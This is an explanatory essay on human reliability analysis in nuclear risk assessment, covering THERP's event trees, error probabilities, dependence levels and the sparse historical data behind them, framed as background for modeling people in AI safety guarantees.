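# Human reliability analysis: what assigning probabilities to human error shows about modeling people in AI safety guarantees

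## Human error as a number in a risk assessment

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the branch of risk assessment that deals with the mistakes people make when they run dangerous machinery. An analyst identifies the errors that could matter in a particular plant or vehicle and estimates how probable each one is. The estimates go into a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that combines them with the frequencies and probabilities of equipment failures to estimate how often accidents will happen. Most of the methods come from nuclear power, but analysts have since applied them to spaceflight, air traffic control and other fields.

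Some researchers want AI systems to come with a mathematical guarantee of safety, proved relative to a world model, which is a formal description of the environment the system will act in. That environment includes people, so the guarantee may need numbers for what they will do. HRA practitioners have been trying to supply such numbers for safety decisions for more than sixty years.

### From a first disturbance to an accident frequency

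A PRA of a nuclear plant starts with an initiating event, a disturbance to normal operation that the plant and its staff must handle, such as a broken cooling pipe or the loss of outside power. The analyst estimates how many times a year this event will happen, then draws an event tree, a diagram that forks at each point where a system or a person either does or fails to do what the situation requires. Each path through the tree is one accident sequence, which ends either in safe recovery or in damage to the reactor core.

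To get the frequency of a sequence, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each branch along the route. The core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all sequences that end in core damage. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, a public introduction by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, lists it as the first of three measures of risk. The other two are the release of radioactivity and the resulting harm to people and land.

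The branch probabilities for equipment come from fault trees. A fault tree breaks down one failure, such as a backup pump that delivers no water, into the faults that could cause it. If any single fault is enough to cause the failure, the analyst adds the faults' probabilities, which is a good approximation when they are small. If several faults must occur together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities.

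A small event tree with invented numbers shows how human error enters a risk assessment. Suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling once in ten years. An emergency pump should then start automatically, but it fails one time in 100. When it fails, the control room crew must start a backup pump by hand, and one time in 100 they fail to do so in time. The backup pump itself fails five times in 1,000.

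| Emergency pump | Crew starts backup pump | Backup pump | Result | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Not needed | Safe | 0.099 |
| Fails | Yes | Works | Safe | 0.00099 |
| Fails | Yes | Fails | Core damage | 0.000005 |
| Fails | No | Never starts | Core damage | 0.00001 |

The two damaging sequences have a combined frequency of 0.000015 a year, or about once in 67,000 years, and the crew's failure accounts for two thirds of the total. An analyst who left the crew out would in effect assume that they never fail, and would report only a third of the total. The backup pump is useless until somebody starts it, so the model needs a failure probability for the person as well as the pump.

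The total also depends on the failure probability chosen for the crew. If the crew fails one time in 1,000, the total drops to 0.000006, and if it fails one time in ten, the total rises to 0.0001. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, estimates of core damage have relatively small uncertainties because engineers understand a reactor's protective systems so well. That understanding is a reason to trust the numbers for pumps, but it does not obviously extend to the crew.

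Real trees are larger. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course that Kelly and Boring (2009) taught for the NRC, includes one with 14 sequences, four of which end in fuel damage. Its headings include emergency flow, firewater injection and an operator restoring flow.

Estimates of the human share of system failures in actual plants vary. *Collection and classification of human reliability data* (1998), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives figures as high as 50% at full power and 70% during low-power operation and shutdown. Such shares are a good reason to include people in the model, but an analyst cannot turn them into probabilities without also knowing how many opportunities people had to make the error. The agency lists the number of opportunities among the data that a risk assessment requires.

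### The basic terms

Analysts call the crew's failure to start the backup pump a human failure event (HFE), meaning a failure that people cause by not acting or by acting wrongly, and that the PRA represents as one event. The term is loose, because the NRC's 2013 glossary ties an HFE to the loss of a component, a system or a function, which differ greatly in size. Paglioni, Mortenson and Groth (2022) argue in *The Human Failure event* that the field has never settled whether an HFE is one failed task or the failure of some larger objective, so different analysts can divide the same scenario into different events. They would keep the term for failed objectives. On their view, the HFE is the failure to get the backup pump going, and a misread gauge is an error that may contribute to it.

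The human error probability (HEP) is the probability that people fail a task on one occasion that calls for it, not per year. With an HEP of 0.01 for starting the backup pump, a crew would fail about once in every 100 real demands. Kelly and Boring put the HEP at 0.001 to 0.01 for average performance, 0.00001 to 0.0001 for exceptionally good performance, and 0.1 to 1 for poor performance. By these figures, people are much less reliable than typical hardware. Kelly and Boring also warn that regulation creates a temptation to push HEPs lower than is realistic.

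Many methods state the human error probability (HEP) as a median with an error factor. Multiplying the median by the error factor gives the upper uncertainty bound, and dividing by it gives the lower. For example, if the median probability of misreading a control-room display is 0.001 and the error factor is 5, the range is 0.0002 to 0.005.

Analysts commonly start with a nominal HEP, the probability of error for a type of task, such as pressing one labeled switch on a control panel, before accounting for particular conditions. They then adjust it for performance shaping factors (PSFs), the conditions that raise or lower the chance of error. Look-alike switches would raise it, and recent practice in a simulator would lower it. Time is the PSF with the most obvious effect. Kelly and Boring work through a sequence in which the crew's tasks take 197.5 minutes in total and core damage occurs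 after six hours, leaving more than two and a half hours to spare. If the crew had only ten minutes to spare, the HEP for the same tasks would be much higher.

Dependence is the change in the probability of one human error when another has already occurred. If an operator misreads the water level and sees no reason to start the pump, a colleague who hears the wrong reading will probably see no reason either. Dependence can greatly change the probability that both errors occur. In a worked fault tree from Kelly and Boring's course, a crew must isolate the reactor coolant system from the system that removes leftover heat. The crew fails if it does not restore signal power (0.01), does not restore control power (0.01), or leaves both of two valves open. Failing to close the first valve has a probability of 0.01 and failing to close the second has 0.5, so the probability of leaving both open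 is 0.005 and the total is 0.025. If each valve had a probability of 0.01, the probability of leaving both open would be only 0.0001, one-fiftieth as much. The 0.5 makes sense if a crew that has missed the first valve is likely to miss the second.

According to Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980), the most common mistake inexperienced analysts make is neglecting the links among operators and between operators and their equipment and surroundings. This neglect makes their estimates too optimistic.

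Recovery means detecting and correcting an error before it has consequences. For example, a shift supervisor may notice that the backup pump is not running and start it. An alarm or an automatic safety system can also catch the error. If the operator fails to start the pump one time in 100, and the supervisor misses that failure one time in ten, the pump stays off one time in 1,000. The one-in-ten figure must already account for dependence between the two errors, since the supervisor may be relying on the same wrong reading as the operator.

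An operator who skips the procedure step for starting a pump makes an error of omission, while one who turns off a pump that should be running makes an error of commission. Omissions are easier to identify because the procedure lists the required steps, whereas nobody can list every wrong thing a crew might do. The NRC's definition of human error excludes malevolent behavior, so both terms apply only to people who mean well.

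### Errors before an accident and errors during it

The backup pump in the small tree failed five times in 1,000. Suppose its fault tree has three entries: the motor does not start (0.003), the pump has no electricity (0.001), or a valve in its pipe is shut (0.001). The shut valve may well be a human error too. A maintenance worker could have closed it to work on the pump some weeks before the accident and forgotten to reopen it. The mistake would have had no effect at the time because nobody needed the pump.

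Analysts call this a pre-initiator error, since it comes before the initiating event. The crew's failure to start the pump is a post-initiator error. The IAEA puts errors that make safety equipment less available in category A, errors that set off a disturbance in category B, and errors made during or after a disturbance in category C. In the example, the category A error is inside the pump's fault tree and not visible in the event tree, while the category C error has its own branch in the event tree.

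Latent errors are those that go unnoticed until something else goes wrong. Kelly and Boring conclude, partly from a study of 37 operating events, that latent errors contribute to accidents at least as much as active errors, which trigger the accidents.

Errors in maintenance are easier to count than errors made during an accident. Maintenance staff open and close valves all the time, and a plant can in principle count how often an inspection finds one in the wrong position, but crews hardly ever face a real accident. Boring (2012), in *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*, notes that data on human performance in rare, high-consequence events are scarce, and that analysts have often had to rely on expert judgment.

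### The three stages of an analysis

Boring divides HRA into modeling, identification and quantification. In the modeling stage, the analyst breaks the job into steps, using procedures, training material and interviews with people who know the plant. "Start the backup pump" might be one step or four: notice the alarm, find the switch, turn it, and check that the indicator light has changed. There is no agreed standard for how detailed the steps should be, so analyses that use different methods are hard to compare.

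In the identification stage, the analyst decides which performance shaping factors (PSFs) affect each step. NRC guidance from 2005 lists 15 as the minimum to consider, while the methods use from one to 50. In the quantification stage, the analyst derives the human error probability (HEP) from the method's own figures, databases, simulations or expert estimates. Kelly and Boring put identification first in their course because they use the word to mean finding the possible errors, but the overall work is much the same.

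To decide whether an HFE needs detailed analysis, an analyst can first give it a deliberately pessimistic HEP, such as 0.5, and run the whole PRA. If the accident frequency hardly changes, the HFE needs no further study. In the small tree above, an HEP of 0.5 for the crew would raise the core damage frequency to 0.0005 a year, more than thirty times the earlier figure, so this HFE would need detailed analysis.

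### From weapons assembly to the control room

HRA began in the 1950s, when staff at Sandia, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, studied human error in aircraft weapons systems. They later studied it in the manufacture and handling of nuclear weapons. In November 1962 Alan Swain of Sandia led a symposium at the Human Factors Society and presented an early version of the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Boring regards as the first formal HRA method. For the rest of the decade Swain and his colleagues collected data on human performance, mainly to support the reliability of weapons assembly.

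In 1969 Swain and Jens Rasmussen, of Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, discussed whether THERP would suit nuclear power. The NRC's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, known as WASH-1400, used THERP for that purpose, with Swain and Henry Guttmann as the human reliability analysts. The study only summarized their work, and they later acknowledged that readers had trouble seeing where the HEPs came from. Swain reported in *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1978) that he and Guttmann had by then spent two years on a fuller account.

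Swain and Guttmann's draft handbook appeared in October 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident, and the final version in 1983. In the draft, they considered the field barely past its infancy, but thought their probabilities adequate for judging the relative merits of equipment and procedures within a plant and for rough comparisons among plants.

Other methods soon followed. SLIM (1984) uses structured expert judgment, and HEART (1986) matches the task being assessed to predefined ones. Swain produced a simplified THERP, called ASEP, in 1987. CREAM and ATHEANA, both from the later 1990s, give more weight to how people think and to the situation they are in. SPAR-H, a simplified descendant of THERP, reached its published form in 2005, and by 2009 one review had counted 39 distinct methods. The NRC has since added IDHEAS-ECA, which breaks a human action into five functions, from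 detecting a problem to coordinating between teams. In 2012, Boring traced every method since THERP back to it, either as a refinement or as an attempt to fix its perceived shortcomings, and described THERP as still the best known and most widely used.

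## How THERP calculates a human error probability

THERP calculates the error probability for a whole task from the error probabilities of its steps. An analyst lists the steps, works out how each could go wrong, and looks up a probability for each error in the tables of Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook. The analyst then adjusts these probabilities and combines them.

In *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, Bell and Swain (1983) organized this work into a sequence of steps and applied them to one example. Their hypothetical reactor has been losing cooling water through a small leak for an hour or more. Two operators in the control room must keep pressure and temperature within limits, start cooling the plant down, and switch the pumps to a new water supply when a storage tank runs low. A third operator leaves the control room to set valves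 by hand.

### Breaking the task into steps

The analyst starts with the written procedure, but it leaves a lot out, so the analyst visits the plant and has an operator talk through the procedure until the analyst could almost do the job alone. In the example, the analyst learns that to "verify" a valve at this plant means to check its position and correct it if it is wrong. The operators also say they know the cooldown procedure too well to bother looking at it. Bell and Swain's sample notes from a plant visit mention chart recorders that are hazy behind nonglare glass and alarm panels numbered from right to left.

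The analyst then makes a table of the steps, with the equipment, the required action, the location and the likely errors for each. Deciding which errors are likely takes judgment. One line of the procedure is an instruction to adjust four valves whose switches sit close together. Bell and Swain count forgetting them as a single error, because an operator who remembers one will remember all four. They also include turning a similar switch beside the fourth by mistake. The valve in the stairwell is the only one there, so they see no chance of the operator confusing it with another.

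The result is 27 possible errors in the control room and four in the work outside it. Nearly all are failures to do what the procedure requires. Analysts using THERP seldom consider actions the procedure does not call for, and they do not usually predict which wrong switch an operator will turn or how that will affect the plant.

### Drawing the HRA event tree

The analyst arranges the errors in an HRA event tree, which shows the steps people take in one task. It differs from the event tree in a PRA, which shows how an accident progresses through the plant's systems. At each fork, the left branch represents doing the step correctly and the right branch represents making the error. The forks follow the order of the steps, so every probability after the first is conditional on what has already happened.

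The tree for the work outside the control room has four forks:

1. The senior operator forgets to order the work.
2. The operator sent out forgets to check the valve in the stairwell.
3. The operator forgets the valves in and around the pump rooms.
4. The operator forgets to seal off the pump rooms.

Any one of these errors counts as a failure of the whole task, so the analyst ends that branch of the tree there. The finished tree has one path with no errors and four that end in failure.

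### Taking a nominal HEP from the tables

Each error then needs a nominal HEP. The handbook's tables for errors of omission depend on the kind of instructions people are following, such as a written procedure or a spoken order. The tables for errors of commission depend on the equipment. These are some of the values in Bell and Swain's example:

| Error | Nominal HEP | Error factor |
|---|---|---|
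| Omitting a step in a long written procedure with no boxes to check off | 0.01 | 3 |
| Misreading a value on a graph | 0.01 | 3 |
| Misreading a value on a chart recorder | 0.006 | 3 |
| Misreading a value on an analog meter | 0.003 | 3 |
| Misreading a value on a digital display | 0.001 | 3 |
| Choosing the wrong switch among similar ones that differ only in their labels | 0.003 | 3 |
| Choosing the wrong switch in a group arranged by function | 0.001 | 3 |
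| Turning a two-position switch the wrong way | 0.0001 | 10 |

If no entry matches the task exactly, the analyst takes the nearest one and may adjust it. The entry has to match the behavior the task demands, even if the equipment is different. Most of the values are extrapolated from tasks outside nuclear power. Bell and Swain advise the analyst to write down the source of each number, because many entries in the handbook have the same value and a reader couldn't otherwise tell which one was used.

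The error factor describes a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal distribution. A lognormal distribution suits an estimate that could be wrong by a multiple, because it treats three times too high and three times too low as equally likely. The nominal HEP is the median, and the lower and upper bounds are the 5th and 95th percentiles. With a nominal HEP of 0.003 and an error factor of 3, the true value has a 90% probability of lying between 0.001 and 0.009.

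The mean of a lognormal distribution is higher than its median, because the long tail on the high side pulls it up. If the median is *m* and the error factor is *F*, the standard deviation of the logarithm is

σ = ln *F* / 1.645

and the mean is

*m* × exp(σ²/2).

The mean is 1.25 times the median for an error factor of 3, 1.6 times for 5, and 2.7 times for 10. An analyst who enters medians in a PRA that requires means will understate the risk, most of all for errors whose probabilities are least certain.

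Bell and Swain say that the bounds rest on subjective judgment and are not confidence limits, even though they are expressed as percentiles. The bounds are meant to cover differences among people, plants and working conditions that the short descriptions in the tables don't specify.

### Adjusting for stress and skill

The nominal HEPs are for a plant in normal operation, with average management controls, an adequate control room, and licensed or qualified staff who have been in their jobs for at least six months. The staff are under no unusual stress and wear no protective clothing. The analyst adjusts the HEPs wherever the actual situation differs from these conditions.

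Some performance shaping factors (PSFs) affect only one error. If a dial is unusually hard to read, the analyst moves the HEP for misreading it toward its upper bound. Other PSFs affect the whole task, and the most common of these are stress and experience. For experienced staff under moderately high stress, the analyst doubles the HEP for a step-by-step action, such as turning a switch, and multiplies the HEP by five for a dynamic task, such as watching a changing reading while doing other work. According to Kelly and Boring, the possible multipliers for stress, type of task and experience are 1, 2, 4, 5 and 10. They call the adjusted figure the basic HEP.

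In the example, the HEP for misreading the pressure chart rises from 0.006 to 0.03 because the operator is monitoring it during an emergency. The HEP for forgetting a step in the control room rises from 0.01 to 0.02. Outside, the operator also has to wear hot, uncomfortable protective clothing, so Bell and Swain double the HEP again, to 0.04. They admit that some analysts might find two doublings too pessimistic.

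The early method used rougher rules. In *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis*, Swain (1963) reported that specialists at Sandia expected badly designed equipment to multiply error rates by ten or more in many cases. They expected poor training and motivation to multiply them by no more than five under usual conditions.

### Applying dependence

The HEPs so far treat each error separately. The analyst then considers whether one error makes the next more likely, and assigns one of five levels of dependence. In the formulas, N is the HEP of the second action on its own, and each formula gives the HEP of that action when the first has failed.

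| Dependence | Conditional HEP | If N is 0.01 | If N is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.06 | 0.145 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.505 | 0.55 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each formula is a weighted average of N and 1. High dependence weights them equally, as if failure of the first action made failure of the second certain half the time and had no effect on it the other half. The weight on 1 is one seventh for moderate dependence and one twentieth for low dependence.

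Suppose an operator has to reopen a valve after maintenance, and a second person has to check it. The operator fails to restore the valve with a probability of 0.003, and the checker misses a closed valve with a probability of 0.1. The valve stays closed only if both fail, so the analyst multiplies 0.003 by the checker's conditional HEP:

| Dependence | Calculation | Probability that the valve stays closed |
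|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.003 × 0.1 | 0.0003 |
| Low | 0.003 × 0.145 | 0.0004 |
| Moderate | 0.003 × 0.23 | 0.0007 |
| High | 0.003 × 0.55 | 0.0017 |
| Complete | 0.003 × 1 | 0.003 |

In 10,000 maintenance jobs with no checker, 30 valves would stay closed. An independent checker would reduce that to three, a moderately dependent one to about seven, and a highly dependent one to about 17.

The formulas also imply that a better checker helps little when dependence is high. If training cut the checker's own HEP from 0.1 to 0.01, an independent check would leave the valve closed one tenth as often. Under high dependence, the probability that the valve stays closed would fall only from 0.0017 to 0.0015, because the conditional HEP cannot go below one half. To reduce that probability much further, the plant would have to make the check more independent, for instance by sending someone from another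 shift who has not been told that the valve is open.

Bell and Swain write that there are no "cut-and-dried rules" for choosing a level of dependence. The analyst first decides whether the two actions are unrelated (zero dependence) or one failure causes the other (complete dependence). If the case falls in between, the level is low when it is much closer to zero and high when it is very close to complete. If the analyst can make neither judgment, the level is moderate. The analyst can also estimate directly how often the second person would repeat the first person's error, then choose the level whose formula gives the closest value.

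As a starting point, the handbook suggests high dependence between two control room operators, and low to moderate dependence between the operators and their shift supervisor. In the leak example, one operator is at the panels while the other directs the man outside by telephone. Bell and Swain judge that the operator on the telephone will mostly trust his colleague but catch about half of his errors, so they choose high dependence. This judgment is reasonable, but another analyst could defend moderate dependence.

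Kelly and Boring distinguish direct dependence, in which one outcome changes the next, from indirect dependence, in which a PSF changes how people affect one another. Stress by itself raises every HEP without creating dependence, but it does create dependence if, for example, it leads operators to leave decisions to the supervisor that they would normally make themselves. The formulas cover only cases in which one failure makes another more likely. If a mistake sets off an alarm that makes everyone more careful, the analyst has to estimate the effect some other way.

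### Adding recovery and summing the failure paths

As in a PRA's event tree, the analyst multiplies the probabilities along each failure path and adds the results. For the work outside the control room, the forgotten order has an HEP of 0.01, because a colleague will remind the senior operator about half the time. The other three errors have HEPs of 0.04.

| Error that ends the path | Calculation | Probability |
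|---|---|---|
| Work never ordered | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Stairwell valve forgotten | 0.99 × 0.04 | 0.040 |
| Pump room valves forgotten | 0.99 × 0.96 × 0.04 | 0.038 |
| Pump rooms not sealed off | 0.99 × 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.04 | 0.036 |
| Any of the four | | 0.124 |

The analyst can check the total by multiplying the four success probabilities and subtracting the product from 1. By this calculation the crew would fail at the outside work about one time in eight.

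The control room tree is longer, with 27 errors. The system analysts, who model the plant's equipment, decide which of these would make the system fail. In the example, they find that 16 would not. They set aside two more for separate study because those concern overriding the emergency water injection, which had featured in the accident at Three Mile Island. The remaining nine errors together give a failure probability of 0.082.

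Bell and Swain recommend leaving most recovery factors out until this point. Recovery factors can only lower the probability of failure, so if a task contributes little to the plant's risk without them, the analyst can stop there. The second operator is also a recovery factor, but Bell and Swain included him early only to illustrate dependence.

The calculation then includes one more recovery factor, the alarm that sounds when the water tank runs low. An operator who forgets to watch the tank may still notice this alarm. The handbook gives a probability of 0.05 for missing any particular alarm when ten sound at once. The probability that the crew forgets the tank and also misses the alarm is 0.0102 × 0.05, or about 0.0005. This lowers the failure probability for the control room work from 0.082 to 0.073. The reduction is small because the alarm helps with only one of the nine errors.

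Bell and Swain also use the tree to compare improvements to the plant. The two most likely errors are misreading the pressure chart and misreading the graph of safe pressures and temperatures. A digital pressure display and a clearer graph would together reduce the failure probability to 0.042. Inaccurate HEPs affect such comparisons less than they affect the total failure probability, because an inaccuracy shared by both versions of the tree partly cancels out.

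### Diagnosis and the time available

The calculation so far assumes that the crew knows what has gone wrong. Most of the handbook's HEPs are for errors in following rules, and Bell and Swain acknowledge that there was relatively little information on errors of interpretation and decision-making. The 1983 handbook has a separate model for these errors, in which the probability of failure depends mainly on time.

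The model, often called a time-reliability curve, gives the probability that the crew has still not diagnosed the event after a given number of minutes. Timing starts when the control room receives a compelling signal that something is wrong. The curve covers the crew as a whole, so the analyst does not need to combine separate HEPs for each operator.

The handbook has two versions, with these median values for a single event:

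| Minutes since the signal | Screening HEP | Nominal HEP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 60 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 1,500 (about a day) | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |

Analysts use the screening values, which are deliberately pessimistic, for a first run of the PRA. They then use the nominal values, which they can adjust for the situation, to analyze in detail the diagnoses that still matter after that run.

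To use the curve, the analyst starts with the time between the signal and the point at which it is too late to act, then subtracts the time the crew needs to carry out the response. Suppose the crew has 50 minutes before the core is damaged, and the manual work takes 20. That leaves 30 minutes for diagnosis, for which the curve gives a nominal HEP of 0.001. The crew can fail either by not diagnosing the problem in time or by diagnosing it and then getting the response wrong. If the response has an HEP of 0.02, the overall probability of failure is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.02, or about 0.021.

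The curve does not suit every event. Some plants have a rule for a particular disturbance, and crews that rehearse it well may respond with almost no hesitation. Bell and Swain say the analyst's main job in that case is to judge how good the rehearsals are.

### Where the calculation is sensitive

Swain wrote in 1963 that predicting human error was "an art as well as a science" because it required considerable judgment. The 1983 method has many more tables and rules, but its result still depends heavily on a few choices by the analyst.

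The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the task. On the second stop outside the control room, the operator has to open or check ten valves. Bell and Swain treat them as one task because operators told them that they think of it that way, so the nominal HEP for forgetting it is 0.01. An analyst who gave each valve an independent HEP of 0.01 would get a probability of 0.096 for forgetting at least one, even though the plant and the operator are the same. Kelly and Boring warn against the other extreme. They say that analysts often misapply THERP by assigning one HEP to a whole task without modeling its subtasks.

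The choice of table entry usually matters less, but it can still change an HEP severalfold. Bell and Swain did not know how the switches in the ventilation room were laid out, so they used 0.003, the value for similar switches that differ only in their labels, instead of 0.001, the value for a well-organized panel. The handbook lists the HEP for misreading an indicator lamp as negligible, but they used 0.001 to keep the error in the tree.

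Dependence has a much larger effect. Bell and Swain chose high dependence between the two operators in the control room. Keeping their basic HEPs for the nine errors, and leaving out the alarm, the other levels would give these totals:

| Dependence between the operators | Probability of failing the control room work |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0.005 |
| Low | 0.013 |
| Moderate | 0.027 |
| High | 0.082 |
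| Complete | 0.15 |

The highest total is about 30 times the lowest. Moving from high to moderate cuts the total to a third, and two careful analysts could easily disagree about which of those levels applies. The error factors in the tables cover the uncertainty in each HEP, but not in the analyst's choice of level. To account for this, an analyst can run the calculation at more than one level and report each result. Bell and Swain recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis whenever an assumption is in doubt.

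The time estimate is the critical input for diagnosis. Between 10 and 30 minutes, the nominal HEP falls by a factor of ten for every ten minutes. If the manual work in the earlier example took 30 minutes instead of 20, the crew would have 20 minutes for diagnosis, and the HEP would be 0.01 instead of 0.001. A crew with ten minutes would have an HEP of 0.1, which is more than the 0.073 that Bell and Swain calculated for all the control room work after the diagnosis.

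## Where THERP's error rates came from

A THERP calculation can be no more accurate than its nominal HEPs, most of which Swain and Guttmann extrapolated from tasks outside nuclear power.

In their 1980 draft, Swain and Guttmann sort their sources into seven groups: nuclear plants, plant simulators, process industries, industrial and military work, field studies, experiments with artificial tasks, and expert opinion. Only the first two involve reactors. They describe the probabilities as derived from "related performance measures and experience", so an entry for operating a reactor valve may be based on a count of mistakes in some other job. In his 1978 summary of the project, Swain also called the data derived and the human error probabilities generic.

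There was little evidence from reactors. In a study for the NRC, *Human Error Probability Estimation Using Licensee Event Reports*, Voska and O'Brien (1984) describe research that their own laboratory, Brookhaven, began in 1980 by counting human errors with pumps and valves at American plants. They say this work provided the first independent nuclear benchmark for HEPs that other analysts had derived or estimated by judgment. Swain and Guttmann published their draft in 1980, so they wrote it without such a benchmark.

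### Laboratory experiments and the AIR Data Store

When Swain described THERP in 1963, his error rates came mainly from the Data Store, which the American Institute for Research (AIR) had compiled in 1962, and from whatever experiments and field records Sandia could find.

The Data Store divides an action into what a person perceives, what they decide and what they then do. For each part it lists features of the equipment or the message and the probability that each will not cause an error. The analyst multiplies the relevant probabilities and subtracts the product from 1 to get the error rate.

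Swain worked through the example of a radio operator who reads an unfamiliar five-digit code to military pilots and then repeats it:

| Feature of the task | Probability of no error |
|---|---|
| The number has four or five digits | 0.9992 |
| The print is clear | 0.9999 |
| The print is an eighth of an inch high | 0.9994 |
| The operator speaks five to ten numbers | 0.9998 |
| The operator repeats the message | 0.9999 |
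| The message is unfamiliar but in common language | 0.9997 |
| All six together | 0.9979 |

The error rate is therefore about 0.002. Swain did not lower it for the second reading, because an operator who has just misread a number will probably see the same wrong number again. He then added an assistant who listens for mistakes and has a 0.15 probability of missing one, a figure he took from studies of inspectors on factory assembly lines. The probability that a wrong code goes out and neither person notices is 0.002 × 0.15, or 0.0003.

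The 0.002 came from laboratory work on reading and speaking, not from observations of radio operators. AIR's researchers had already multiplied the experimental error rates by about 0.008 to estimate the rates in real operations. So the Data Store's figure of 0.0008 for misreading a four- or five-digit number would correspond to an experiment in which people misread about one number in ten.

It made sense to reduce the laboratory rates, because psychologists often make their tasks hard on purpose so that frequent errors let them compare two conditions with fewer subjects. Swain thought error rates in ordinary operations were often at least 100 times lower, but he also gave reasons why they could be higher. A working operator has several tasks competing for attention, which can raise or lower the error rate for any one of them, and laboratory stress is not much like the stress of some real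 operations. A single multiplier cannot represent all of these effects, so the corrected rates were at best right on average.

Sandia's staff checked some predicted error rates from the Data Store against actual errors in factory assembly and inspection, and found that they differed by a factor of three or four at most. Sandia therefore claimed accuracy only to within a factor of five. This is evidence for the figures, but it comes from routine factory work, and Swain himself wrote that there had not been nearly enough validation.

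### An error rate for emergencies

Swain had less evidence about errors made by people in danger. AIR investigators had studied how crews of B-50 bombers handled emergencies such as power loss and brake failure, and had judged 16% of the crews' critical actions ineffective. The aircraft commanders, who averaged about 3,000 hours of flying time, did no better than the crews as a whole.

Sandia's specialists tried to learn more from the same data by sorting the 22 types of emergency into the most and the least stressful. The error rate was about 16% in both groups. Swain thought that either the emergencies were all about equally stressful or the specialists had sorted them wrongly. He preferred the first explanation, and Sandia adopted an error rate of 10 to 20% for similar tasks that pilots perform under high stress. For other members of an aircrew, who have fewer things to do at once, it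 used 5 to 15%.

These ranges depend on the analyst's judgment that a task resembles flying a damaged bomber. Swain thought the figures were probably no more than ten times too high on average, but he could not say how far they might be too low, which matters more for a safety analysis.

The problem persisted in the nuclear work. The stress chapter of the 1980 draft has a section headed "The Data Problem", which discusses two sets of outside studies. The draft then derives an HEP for nuclear plant tasks under extremely high stress.

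### A box of file cards

In 1963 Swain hoped that somebody would soon begin a large computerized data bank. He wanted it to hold both the average and the spread of each error rate, and to describe the people and conditions behind it. Sandia started its own, but Rigby (1967), in *The Sandia Human Error Rate Bank (SHERB)*, admitted that it was still "merely a small number of file cards" in a small box, and some rough notes.

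The bank grew out of a contract with the University of New Mexico, under which psychology graduate students searched the literature for error rates in production work. By 1967 Sandia had a bibliography of 5,000 items and about 3,000 of the papers on microfilm. The staff meant to put all the usable data on cards, but more urgent work kept delaying this.

Rigby's sample card covers electrical connectors in nuclear weapons. Between January 1960 and August 1961 inspectors examined 12,587 of them and found 51 defects that they attributed to human error:

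| Defect | Number found | Rate per connector |
|---|---|---|
| Bent pins | 19 | 0.0015 |
| Missing parts | 12 | 0.00095 |
| External damage | 11 | 0.00087 |
| Improper mating | 9 | 0.0007 |
| All defects | 51 | 0.004 |

This is good data by the standards of the field, because the inspections were exhaustive and the number of connectors supplies the denominator. But the card has "n/a" for the spread of the rate, the number and kind of workers, and their working environment. An analyst who wanted to apply the 0.004 to an electrician in a power plant would not know whether the weapons workers were more experienced or had worked in better light.

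To use the bank, an analyst flipped through the cards looking for one that matched the task. If several fitted, the analyst picked the most appropriate, "or least inappropriate", as Rigby put it. If none did, the analyst searched the literature and worked out an estimate on paper, with "a lot of soul searching". Rigby wrote that Sandia depended heavily on extrapolating from known tasks to unknown ones, no matter how different the two were.

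Some of the cards held estimates that Sandia's own staff had made for earlier projects and kept for reuse, so a colleague's old judgment could be filed alongside a count of 12,587 connectors. When Rigby rated the available kinds of data, he scored the unanalyzed opinion of one individual well for availability and coverage but poorly for reliability and validity.

He was also unusually frank about the demand for the numbers. "Usually, no one is really concerned with the accuracy of our figures," he wrote, yet almost everyone would listen if there were figures. He thought an analyst's contribution depended mainly on how quickly the analyst could produce relevant and acceptable estimates. Engineers who accept figures without concern for their accuracy have little reason to seek more accurate ones.

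The bank was still under discussion some years later. The proceedings of a U.S. Navy workshop on human reliability (Jenkins, ed., 1971) included a paper by Swain on how to develop a bank of human error rates.

### From the Reactor Safety Study to the handbook

Swain and Guttmann had to produce HEPs for WASH-1400, the NRC's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, before such a bank existed. They presented the handbook as an expansion of that analysis, and their 1980 draft includes a table of general error rates taken directly from the study.

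If the study and the handbook give the same HEP for a task, the agreement is not independent confirmation, because the same two men supplied the figures for both, five years apart.

The values also suggest that a good deal of judgment went into them. The 1983 tables give 0.001 for choosing the wrong switch in a well-arranged group, 0.003 for choosing the wrong one among look-alikes, and 0.01 for omitting a step in a long procedure, so each value is about three times the one before. Measured rates aren't usually spaced so evenly, as the connector card shows.

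Rounding is reasonable. Rigby remarked that one significant digit usually reflected the accuracy of the data, and a value of 0.0027 for the switch would have implied a precision that nobody had. But because of the rounding, an analyst who reads 0.003 in a table cannot tell whether the entry is a rounded measurement or just the step on the scale that seemed about right.

The ranking of the entries probably has better support than their exact values. Psychologists and equipment designers had plenty of evidence that people confuse similar switches more often than well-separated ones. But only error counts from control rooms could settle whether people do so three times as often there, and whether the lower rate is one in 1,000 or one in 300.

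### Why event reports did not fill the gap

American nuclear plants have had to report certain unsafe or potentially unsafe events to their regulator since the 1960s. By 1984 there were more than 30,000 of these licensee event reports, and many described human errors. The reports look like an obvious source of error rates from real reactors.

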